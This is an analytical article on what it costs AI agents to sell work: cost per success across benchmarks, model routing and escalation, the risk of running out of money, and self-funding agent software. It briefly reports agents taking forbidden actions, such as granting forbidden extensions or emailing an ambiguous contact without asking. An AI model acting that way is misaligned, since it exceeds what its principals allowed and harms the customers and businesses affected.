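Li and colleagues estimated costs using the cheapest suitable prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, as of 20 September 2026. The table shows nine of the models. Prices are for new input and output, per million tokens.

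| Model | Input / output price | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Tasks done in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | $0.079 | 61.9% | $0.127 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $0.086 | 65.4% | $0.131 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.57 / $2.40 | $0.054 | 37.7% | $0.142 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | $0.20 / $2.50 | $0.091 | 51.7% | $0.177 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.00 / $25.00 | $0.170 | 58.3% | $0.291 | 231 |
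| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $0.316 | 66.5% | $0.475 | 241 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.04 / $2.08 | $0.221 | 43.3% | $0.512 | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $0.25 / $0.75 | $0.064 | 4.7% | $1.365 | 0 |
| o3-pro | $20.00 / $80.00 | $3.63 | 19.3% | $18.80 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. Mistral Large 3 cost 19% less per attempt than Sol but failed 95% of the time, so each success cost nearly 11 times as much. MiniMax M2.5, the model that can run for about a dollar an hour, did even worse. Each attempt cost only 0.6 cents, but just 19 of 10,140 succeeded, so each success cost $3.13.

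Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, but it cost 3.6 times as much per success as GPT-5.4. Its lead of one percentage point is well within the margin of error.

These costs are minimums for this kind of work. The test restored the company's records before every attempt, but a real agent that granted a forbidden extension would have to undo it before trying again, if it detected the mistake. The estimates also leave out the cost of servers and of any harm from failures.

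The gaps between models were much smaller on easy work. Eight of the models had success rates of 91% to 95% when writing short Python functions, but the same eight ranged from 19% to 67% on the business tasks. If every model succeeds nine times in ten, the one that costs least per attempt almost always costs least per finished task.

### Why token prices mislead

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same prices for new input, cached input and output, but an attempt cost 86% more on Opus 5. The difference must come from how many tokens each model used and how much of the text came from the cache. GPT-5.6 Sol's prices were at least a third higher than GPT-5.4's for every kind of token, yet an attempt cost 8% less on Sol. Mistral Large 3's prices for new input and output were at most an eighth of Sol's, but most of that advantage was already gone in the cost per attempt, which doesn't account for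 failures.

A missing cache discount can also cancel out a low price. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with an input price of $0.17, had no listed discount for cached text. An attempt with it cost 5.6 cents, slightly more than with Kimi K2.6, whose input price is three times as high.

Counting tokens without their prices is just as misleading. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, on 40 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and software. Each agent received a skill, a folder of human-written instructions for that type of task. An automatic check decided whether each of three runs succeeded.

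The larger model used 13% fewer tokens, so at equal token prices the two would have cost almost the same. At OpenAI's actual prices, the larger model cost 4.1 cents per task and the smaller one 0.6 cents. The larger model succeeded on 64% of runs and the smaller one on 42.5%. Across three versions of the instructions, moving to the larger model raised success by 18 to 27 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 4.6 to 6.5. With only 40 tasks, the estimates of these gains are imprecise. Xu and Wu formally tested two of the gains, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

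The smaller model cost about 1.5 cents per success and the larger one about 6.3 cents (average cost divided by average success rate). The instructions raised the smaller model's success rate from 27% to 42.5% without raising its cost per task. Shortening the instructions saved no money, because 95% of the agents' input was already billed at the cached rate.

### When the agent has to succeed every time

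An agent needs a 90% success rate when the charge for failing a job is nine times the payment for completing it. No model in the business test reached that rate across a whole field of work. Kimi K3 came closest, with 82% in retail. An agent facing such a charge would have to take only the jobs its model does dependably.

Counting only the tasks a model completed in all 20 trials changes the ranking. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.4 on average, but it completed 231 tasks in all 20 trials, against 128 for GPT-5.4. When Li and colleagues divided each model's total spending by this count, Astra moved from eighth place to second, at $7.45 per task, just behind GPT-5.4 at $6.80. Opus 5 moved from twelfth to fourth, at $13.30, while Qwen3.8 27B fell from fourth to eighth. Elsewhere, the paper reports that some models completed a larger share of tasks in all 20 trials (30.6% for GPT-5.4,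 when 128 tasks would be 25.2%), which makes the exact order less certain.

The seven-dollar figure is the cost of trying every task 20 times, divided by the number of tasks the model completed every time. It is closer to the cost of finding one kind of job the model can do dependably than to the cost of doing that job once. Once the agent knows which jobs those are, each takes one attempt, or about 17 cents with Astra and 9 cents with GPT-5.4 at average cost. Astra costs about twice as much per job but could serve nearly twice as many kinds of customer request. A perfect record still leaves some doubt, because a model that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

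Of Astra's successes, 78% came from tasks that it never failed. The equivalent shares were 39% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps only an agent that can choose its jobs. An agent that took every job would earn more with GPT-5.4 than with Astra, whatever the payment or failure charge, because GPT-5.4 succeeds more often and costs half as much.

Cheap models did better in *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a weaker test of consistency. Models did 161 office tasks three times each. The tasks ranged from simple scheduling to work across several connected services. A run passed if it scored at least 75%, and any forbidden action reduced the score to zero. In one task, the agent had to email "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contained three people named Zhang. Nine of 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they picked one without asking.

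The table shows the seven models for which Ye and colleagues reported costs. The last column is the cost of running every task three times, divided by the number of tasks solved all three times.

| Model | Cost per run | Solved in all three runs | Cost per task solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
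| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the cheapest per finished task because it solved about two thirds as many tasks as Opus 4.6 at a thirteenth of the cost per run. On the business tasks, Mistral Large 3 cost more per finished task than GPT-5.4 because each attempt cost three quarters as much but succeeded only a fourteenth as often.

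GPT-5.4 was among the cheapest models per success on the business tasks but among the most expensive here, perhaps partly because Ye and colleagues set every model to its highest level of reasoning. At the lowest level, GPT-5.4 wrote less than half as many tokens and made fewer tool calls, but still solved 57.8% of tasks in all three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result, however, fell from 55.9% to 32.3% without the extra reasoning. Changing this setting can affect both cost and success as much as changing models, so it makes sense for a seller to test it before paying for a different model.

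Unreliable tools also raise costs. When each call to an outside service had a 60% chance of failing or stalling, Opus 4.6's share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. That would raise its cost per task from $2.67 to about $3.35, even if each run cost no more. Models still solved nearly as many tasks at least once, so they mainly became less consistent.

### Work that a buyer can reject

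*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to commissioned work, writing training tasks for AI models. AI developers buy such tasks and usually accept or reject them one at a time. The agent received an existing task, along with records of DeepSeek V4 Pro attempting it, and had 45 minutes to write a new one. The new task was usable if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it in one to four of six attempts and it had none of eight defects, such as being a near copy of the original or giving away the answer.

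Each agent made 48 deliveries. The number of usable ones below follows from the reported costs.

| Model | Cost per delivery | Usable, out of 48 | Cost per usable delivery | Minutes per usable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.50 | 5 | $4.81 | 410 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | $1.53 | 7 | $10.49 | 283 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | 9 | $11.88 | 244 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | 9 | $18.69 | 258 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.77 | 10 | $27.69 | 202 |

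The cheapest model had by far the lowest cost per usable delivery, although it succeeded half as often as the most expensive one. It was good at matching the required difficulty, but 7 of the 12 deliveries that did so had disqualifying defects. Luo and colleagues suggest that it stayed too close to the originals. Each model had only five to ten successes, so small differences between the success rates mean little.

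These costs exclude checking, and which model is cheapest depends on how much each check costs. Getting one usable delivery means checking an average of 9.6 deliveries from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 5.3 from Kimi K3 or 4.8 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 is the cheapest of the five models when a check costs between about $1.66 and $30, which is 50 seconds to 15 minutes of a person's time at $120 an hour. Kimi K3, the mid-priced model, is therefore the best choice for most work that a person has to review.

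Giving Kimi K3 three hours instead of 45 minutes did not lower its cost per usable task. With the extra time, it produced about three times as many usable tasks for 3.4 times the money, or $12.62 per task.

A technical fault could change the cost more than the choice of model. GLM-5.3's cache never worked during the test, so its actual bill was $747. Luo and colleagues estimated that the bill would have been $168 with normal caching, and used that figure to calculate a cost of $18.69 per usable delivery. Based on the actual bill, each usable delivery cost $83, which would make GLM-5.3 by far the most expensive model.

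Which model costs more also depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost almost three times as much per attempt as GPT-5.6 Sol on the business tasks, but less than a tenth as much here. The two studies used different price lists and software, but the gap is so large that a seller can't safely use a model's cost on one kind of job to predict its cost on another.

### Cost compared with human work

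Test results often overstate what a model can do at a reasonable price. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at high spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Published time horizons are closer to the first measure, which shows what a model can do when cost hardly matters. An agent that sells its work needs the second measure, which has no finite value if the model cannot reach the score.

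Ord derived hourly costs from METR's chart, which plots a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time) against spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line with a slope of 1 represents a constant cost per human-hour of work. Ord moved such a line until it just touched a model's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. A 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by more than 10% before that point and by less than 10% after it. At what he called the saturation point, the same increase extends the horizon by only 1%.

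Grok 4 cost $0.40 per human-hour at its sweet spot and $13 where its curve began to level off, 33 times as much. For o3, the cost rose from $40 to $350 between the same two points. Running a strong model on fairly easy work may therefore be cheaper than running a weaker one at its limit.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per human-hour, at both points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, so that practical use would fall further behind the published horizons. The evidence is thin because it comes from one chart with a handful of models, and he did not calculate a trend or plot costs against release dates. METR may also have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, which were the expensive ones, so correcting the estimates would probably weaken the pattern. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead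 of dollars, shows a smaller gap between these models and the rest.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that the ratio of a frontier model's cost to a person's, on tasks at the model's 50% horizon, did not increase from one model to the next. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have a higher ratio than shorter ones. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. At a wage of $120 an hour, that cap is $3.75 for each hour the work would take a person.

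This result is more relevant to an agent that must cover its own costs, because it measures progress under a tight budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* helps explain how total bills could still rise. A model might spend $8 on a task that takes a human four hours and $2 on one that takes an hour, but both cost $2 per human-hour. A rising bill is a problem for the seller only if it rises faster than the value of the work.

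Ord has also argued that progress relying on more computing per task could remain expensive, because running costs recur with every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI accepts much of this but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for both sides. Much of the progress on difficult tests had required more expensive models, but the price of matching an older score had fallen very fast.

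Waiting can favour a seller, because an agent that relies on the newest model for its longest tasks may pay an impractical price at first, while one that sells work last year's models could do benefits from falling costs. Prices could still rise for a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of frontier models, particularly for agents that read long records, but it predicts that cheaper models will quickly catch up with today's frontier.

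### How much a job must pay to justify a better model

The table gives the earlier payment threshold (extra cost divided by extra chance of success) for the four studies. For the office tasks, it uses the share solved in all three runs as a rough success rate.

| Study | Change of model | Extra cost per attempt | Extra success, in points | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.5 | $0.03 | 21.7 | $0.16 |
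| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.4 | $0.007 | 3.5 | $0.20 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 5 | $0.23 | 1.1 | $20 |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash to GLM 5 Turbo | $0.06 | 8.7 | $0.70 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM 5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.36 | 11.2 | $3.20 |
| Ye and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.16 | 2.5 | $6.40 |
| Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3 | $1.73 | 8.3 | $21 |
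| Luo and colleagues | Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol | $3.54 | 2.1 | $170 |

In the first three studies, the cheapest sensible option earns the most only on tasks that pay less than a dollar. Gemini 3 Flash had by far the lowest cost per reliably solved task, but an agent paid $2 for each office task would earn more with GLM 5 Turbo, and one paid $5 would earn more with Sonnet 4.6. Someone paid $120 an hour earns $5 in two and a half minutes, so many useful office tasks would be worth at least $5. Writing training tasks is the exception, because each attempt costs dollars and even the best model usually fails.

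The last step up, to the most expensive model, pays off much less often. It raises the success rate by one to three percentage points in these comparisons, so the minimum payment that justifies it ranges from $6.40 to $170 per job. Those thresholds are also the least certain, since a small error in the success rates would change them a lot. Mid-priced models therefore earn the most over the widest range of payments. On the business tasks, GPT-5.4 was the best of all 18 models for any payment between about 20 cents and $20, assuming one attempt per job and no penalty for failure.

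On business tasks that pay $5 for success and carry a $20 charge for failure, Opus 5 does slightly better than GPT-5.4, but both lose money. An agent would have to succeed about 80% of the time to break even, and neither model reaches 70%. The agent could still make money by accepting only the tasks that Opus 5 or Astra completed every time, but it would have to identify them in advance.

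## Using a cheap and an expensive model together

An agent that can tell easy jobs from hard ones can do the easy ones on a cheap model and pay for an expensive model only when it needs to. It can make that choice before the job starts or after a first attempt fails.

### Routing and escalation

In routing, a program called a router chooses a single model for each job before any work starts. It reads the job description, estimates how likely each model is to succeed and what each would cost, and sends the job to the model with the best balance of the two. A router usually learns from records of which models solved which past jobs.

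With escalation, the cheaper model tries every job first. The agent checks the result, delivers it if it passes, and otherwise gives the job to the stronger model. The agent doesn't have to predict how difficult a job will be, but it pays for two attempts at every job it escalates.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) described an early version of escalation for language models, called a cascade. In one test, the system judged from a news headline which way the gold price was moving. GPT-J, a very cheap model, answered first. A small scoring model, trained on answers already known to be right or wrong, then rated the answer from 0 to 1. The system accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. It sent the rest to a second cheap model with a lower threshold, and GPT-4 answered whatever remained.

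Using cheap models together with GPT-4 cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate, because the cheap models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong. The largest saving in the paper was 98%. But each test item was a single short question with a known answer, which makes it easy to train a model to score the answers. An agent's job may take 50 steps and have no known answer.

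### What escalation earns

The two invented models succeed 40% and 80% of the time, at $0.10 and $2 per attempt, and each accepted job pays $20. Suppose the agent has a free and perfect check. The cheaper model attempts every job and the stronger one takes over 60% of them, so the average cost per job is

$0.10 + 0.6 × $2 = $1.30

If the stronger model can solve every job that the cheaper one solves, using both doesn't increase the number of jobs solved. The agent still gets paid for 80% of jobs, but it makes $14.70 per job, compared with $14.00 for the stronger model alone. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the agent would get paid for 88% of jobs and make $16.30 per job. The $14.70 is the safer estimate, since jobs that one model fails tend to be hard for others too.

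If checking the result costs nothing, trying the cheaper model first saves money whenever its success rate is higher than its cost as a share of the stronger model's. In the 50-step job priced earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs 1/61 as much as Claude Fable 5.2, so it would need to succeed only slightly more than 1.6% of the time to save money.

The saving can't exceed the stronger model's $2 cost, so it is small next to a $20 payment but matters more on lower-paid jobs. At $4.75 per job, using either model alone yields an average profit of $1.80, while escalating failed jobs from the cheaper model to the stronger one yields $2.50. Below $3, the agent should drop failed jobs instead, because the stronger model solves only two thirds of them and the average payment wouldn't cover its $2 cost.

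The gain also disappears quickly when the check misses failures, because the agent then delivers bad work that the stronger model might have fixed. The table shows the profit per job, assuming the agent checks only the cheaper model's work.

| Cheaper model's failures that the check misses | No failure charge | $20 failure charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14.70 | $10.70 |
| 5% | $14.36 | $9.96 |
| 10% | $14.02 | $9.22 |
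| 25% | $13.00 | $7.00 |
| All | $7.90 | −$4.10 |
| Stronger model alone | $14.00 | $10.00 |

Without a failure charge, escalation stops being worthwhile once the check misses about one failure in 10. With a $20 charge, the limit is about one in 20. The check can be strict, because rejecting good work costs the agent only $2 for an unnecessary second attempt, while missing a failure costs it $11.33 on average, even without a charge.

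A perfect router would do slightly better than escalation, at $14.76 per job, because it would never spend ten cents on an attempt that was going to fail. An imperfect router can easily do worse than no router. Each job it correctly sends to the cheaper model saves $1.90, while each job it wrongly sends there loses $11.43 on average. To break even, it has to be right about six times in seven when it picks the cheaper model. Barkan and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which contracts they could complete, so an agent probably shouldn't use its own model as the router.

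### Giving small models part of a job

An agent can also use different models within one job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models are good enough for most of the calls an agent makes. The paper defines small models as those that run well on a common consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

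"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues mainly that agents use very little of what a large model can do. Many calls are narrow and repetitive, such as interpreting a simple command, filling in the details for a tool or writing a message from a template. A developer can record 10,000 to 100,000 examples of such calls and train a small model on them. By the paper's estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. A large model would still handle planning and unexpected errors.

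Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent uses its model for, and did not make the replacements and measure the results.

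They consider the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that a developer can train the small model for the task, let it reason for longer, and break the work into pieces simple enough that broad understanding hardly matters. They are less sure about a second objection, that large providers can serve a general model cheaply because they keep their hardware busy. They accept that the answer depends on the case. The objection is strong for a single agent with little work.

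*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. Neither argument adequately accounts for how errors compound over many steps. Suppose the stronger invented model takes 50 steps per job, and the agent moves 30 of them to a small model at a twentieth of the price. If every step costs the same on a given model, the computing cost per job falls from $2 to $0.86. But if the small model gets 99% of its steps right, the share of jobs completed successfully falls from 80% to 68%, so the agent loses an average of about $2.50 in payments per job to save $1.14.

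To break even on the change, the small model would have to get about 99.3% of its steps right. In Siraj and Barbati's tests, Qwen3 8B reached that accuracy on order totals but not on account changes. Small models can therefore take over some steps safely, particularly where a program can catch their mistakes, but a seller would need to measure which ones.

Switching models partway through a job costs extra because one model cannot reuse text that another has cached. If the agent moves the 50-step job to Fable 5.2 after 25 steps, Fable has to read 60,000 tokens at full price. That costs 48 cents, a fifth of what the whole job would cost on Fable. Giving the second model a short, separate task with its own instructions avoids most of this expense.

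### Tests on multi-step work

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested the limits of small models. They collected 753 search and coding tasks and had experts record how long each took, from a few seconds to an hour. They ran four Qwen3 models on the tasks. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and cost between $0.05 and $0.36 per million tokens.

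On tasks that took a person six seconds or less, the smallest model's success rate was 87% of the largest model's in search and 92% in coding. On tasks that took 12.5 minutes to an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%. The larger models did not make up for their higher prices by using fewer tokens on long tasks.

The researchers then built a system that chooses a model by auction:

1. Each model writes a short plan for the task, which serves as its bid.
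2. The system estimates the cost from the model's price and the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to mean longer and less reliable work.
3. It estimates the value from scores that all four models give the plan, and from a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains.
4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally.
5. Any cheaper model can then revise its plan after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past tasks. If a revised plan scores better, its author takes the job.

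Only the final winner carries out the task, and the auction adds less than 1% to the cost on average. Alazraki and colleagues compared the auction with the largest model alone, with three routers that read only the task description, and with FrugalGPT-style escalation. The table shows success rates by how long the tasks take a person.

| Human time, up to | Search, largest model | Search, escalation | Search, auction | Coding, largest model | Coding, escalation | Coding, auction |
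|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 87.5% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 30 seconds | 87.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 82.0% |
| 2.5 minutes | 68.8% | 66.3% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 56.3% | 69.0% |
| 12.5 minutes | 32.9% | 30.5% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 18.5% | 30.4% |
| 60 minutes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 22.8% | 10.1% | 26.1% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.36 | $0.51 | $0.21 | $0.36 | $0.57 | $0.27 |

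The auction cost less than the largest model and succeeded more often at every length. It cut the average price by 42% in search and 25% in coding. For an agent that sells its work, the extra successes would usually be worth more than the savings. On a search job that uses a million tokens and pays $20, the auction would save 15 cents on computing, while raising the success rate by 3.5 percentage points would bring in another 70 cents on average.

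Escalation did badly on everything but the easiest coding tasks. On coding tasks longer than six seconds, its average price was $0.61, exactly the combined price of the three larger models, so it seems to have run all three on nearly every task. Yet it solved fewer tasks than the largest model did alone. If it did run all three, it must have rejected some of the largest model's correct answers. The fault would then lie with the scoring model, which had to judge the result of a long piece of work, and an agent with good tests could do much better.

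The routers were also disappointing. One cost $0.05 per million tokens on the longest coding tasks, the same as the smallest model, but solved only 6.3% of them. Another nearly always chose the largest model, so it saved little. A third cut costs by 22% in search and 14% in coding, but was slightly less accurate in both.

These results come from one family of models. The largest is far less capable than frontier models and costs about seven times as much as the smallest. V4.1 Flash and Fable 5.2 differ much more in price and perhaps in ability. Some of the auction's gain may come from making a plan before starting, which a single model could do too. Even with the auction, the system failed on about three quarters of the longest coding tasks, so an agent that gets only one attempt per job could not rely on it for work of that length.

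### When money is running out

The right model can also depend on how much money the agent has left. An agent with balance B that spends c per attempt can afford B/c attempts. If they are independent, its chance of running out before its first payment is

(1 − p)^(B/c)

Suppose the agent has $20 left and the available jobs are hard. A stronger model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so the agent can afford ten attempts and has an 11% chance of failing at all of them. A cheaper model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, so the agent can afford 200 attempts and has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of failing at all of them.

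If each job pays $20, the stronger model makes more per attempt, $2.00 against $0.90. It is also riskier, because its cost per success is $10 rather than $2. A balance of five times the cost per success, which is $50 for the stronger model and $10 for the cheaper one, keeps the agent's risk of running out of money below 1%.

The danger continues after the first payment. Let x be the chance that an agent with enough money for a single attempt eventually runs out. It either fails at once, or succeeds and has enough for V/c more attempts, all of which it must then use up. So

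x = (1 − p) + p·x^(V/c)

and an agent with enough money for n attempts runs out with probability xⁿ. For the stronger model at $20 per job, x is about 0.83, so an agent that starts with $20 has a 16% chance of running out at some point. If jobs pay $12, it still makes an average profit of 40 cents per attempt, but its chance of running out rises to 47%. The cheaper model's risk stays negligible at either payment.

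An agent could therefore use the stronger model while it has a comfortable reserve and switch to the cheaper one when its balance gets low. This works only if jobs are plentiful and computing is the main cost. If each attempt also costs 50 cents in server time and fees, the agent can afford only 33 attempts with the cheaper model and eight with the stronger one. The chance of running out of money before the first payment is then 18% with the cheaper model and 17% with the stronger one, so switching no longer reduces the risk. Failures also tend to have common causes, such as a badly written advertisement, so the true risk is higher with both models.

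### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, software built around this kind of pressure, in a post reproduced by Bankless. Each copy has a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing. It runs in a loop and can write programs, rent servers and register web addresses.

Conway Research's *Automaton* moves through four settings as its funds fall, according to its documentation. In the normal setting, it uses a frontier model. When funds are low, it switches to a cheaper model, runs scheduled checks less often and drops non-essential tasks. In the critical setting, it cuts computing to a minimum and looks for any source of income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. The documentation does not show that the cheaper model can earn enough to restore the balance. If it cannot, the switch only makes the remaining money last longer.

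Bankless points out that an agent of this kind uses its model every time it checks for work, so checking less often saves money. If each check reads 10,000 uncached tokens and the agent checks every ten minutes, Fable 5.2 costs $11.52 a day before the agent has done any work, while V4.1 Flash costs 22 cents a day at off-peak rates. A $20 balance would last less than two days on Fable and about three months on Flash. Using a cheap model to look for work and a stronger one to do it is probably the easiest way for such an agent to save money.

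No independent figure for Automaton's earnings appears to be public. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, quotes the project's website as saying of the first copy, "It is earning", but gives no figures. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen is vague about which strategies make money because, he says, profitable agents do not reveal their methods, and he expects most attempts to fail. He also reportedly loads server credits $1,000 at a time and has maxed out his own credit cards to meet demand. That suggests many people are running the software, but does not show that the agents earn what they spend.

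## How much paid work AI models complete in tests

The cost studies show what a finished task costs, but none recorded what a customer had paid for the same work. Other tests measure earnings, either by using freelance jobs with known prices or by giving the agent a simulated business to run.

OpenAI built an early test of paid work, SWE-Lancer, in 2025. It used more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, which had paid $1 million in total. In some jobs the model had to write code that passed automated tests, while in others it only had to choose the same proposal as the original manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, earned about $400,000. That total is now out of date, and it overstated what the model could have earned by doing the work because it included fees for choosing proposals.

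### Freelance projects with known prices

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*, including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. They bought past projects from experienced Upwork freelancers and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, the professional's finished version, and the time and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was 28.9 hours and $633, or roughly $20 an hour, far below the $120 an hour used in earlier examples.

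Three reviewers compare the AI agent's work on each project with the professional's version. The agent gets credit only if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. This standard is stricter than many customers would apply, though the reviewers forgive small flaws that the professional's version shares. They agreed with each other 94% of the time.

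At launch, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Common reasons for rejection were poor quality (46% of deliveries), missing parts (36%) and corrupted or unusable files (18%). Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A program could detect corrupted files and short videos before delivery, but it couldn't detect amateurish drawings.

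The software around the model also affected how many projects it completed. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen.

### Revenue minus running costs

Mazeika and colleagues published enough to estimate whether these agents would have covered their computing costs. They added up the original prices of the projects that each agent completed, and reported that a delivery cost $2.34 to produce on average. The steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time, are:

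1. It completed 5 of the 240 projects, with a combined price of $1,280.
2. At $2.34 each, 240 attempts cost $562.
3. Its surplus was $1,280 − $562 = $718, or about $3 per project attempted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had lower token prices, completed two projects worth $210. At the same cost per attempt, it would have lost $352. The table repeats the calculation for the other agents. The last column shows each agent's revenue divided by 240, the most it could have spent per attempt without losing money.

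| Agent | Projects completed | Revenue | Revenue minus $562 | Break-even cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $1,158 | $7.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $718 | $5.33 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | $618 | $4.92 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $296 | $3.58 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | −$42 | $2.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | −$352 | $0.88 |

An agent that failed 39 times in 40 could therefore have covered its computing costs, because one accepted project paid for dozens of failures.

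The comparison between models is less certain, because $2.34 is the average cost across all the agents and each agent's cost is not public. Gemini would have broken even at 88 cents per attempt. It would have earned more than Sonnet after costs only if each attempt cost at least $4.46 less than Sonnet's. That is possible, since the researchers allowed up to $30 per project, but the gap would be unusually large for an average of $2.34.

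Luck also affects how much a model earns. Gemini would have made a profit if it had completed one more project at the average price. Sonnet and Grok completed the same number of projects, but Sonnet's were worth 49% more.

Even the profitable agents would have taken up their customers' time. Reviewers took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge each delivery, and that time is worth about $4 at the freelancers' rate. Deducting this cost would have turned Sonnet's surplus into a loss.

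### The leaders in 2026

Scores have risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Google's Gemini Argon (17.1%).

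Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. In the July round, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent criticised each delivery, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

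The Center for AI Safety did not publish the revenue or average spending for these runs, so their profit is unknown. The table uses the success rates to calculate the break-even cost per attempt, which is the most an agent could spend without losing money, under two assumptions about what the completed projects were worth. The first uses the average for all 240 projects, about $600 (from a total value of $143,991). The second uses $231, the average price of the projects that the six agents completed in 2025, which were mostly cheaper ones.

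| Model | Success rate | Break-even cost at $600 | Break-even cost at $231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $247 | $95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $125 | $48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | $7.50 | $2.90 |

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, it would have lost money under either assumption. If Opus 4.8 had spent its full $50, it would have just broken even at $600. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects did not reach them.

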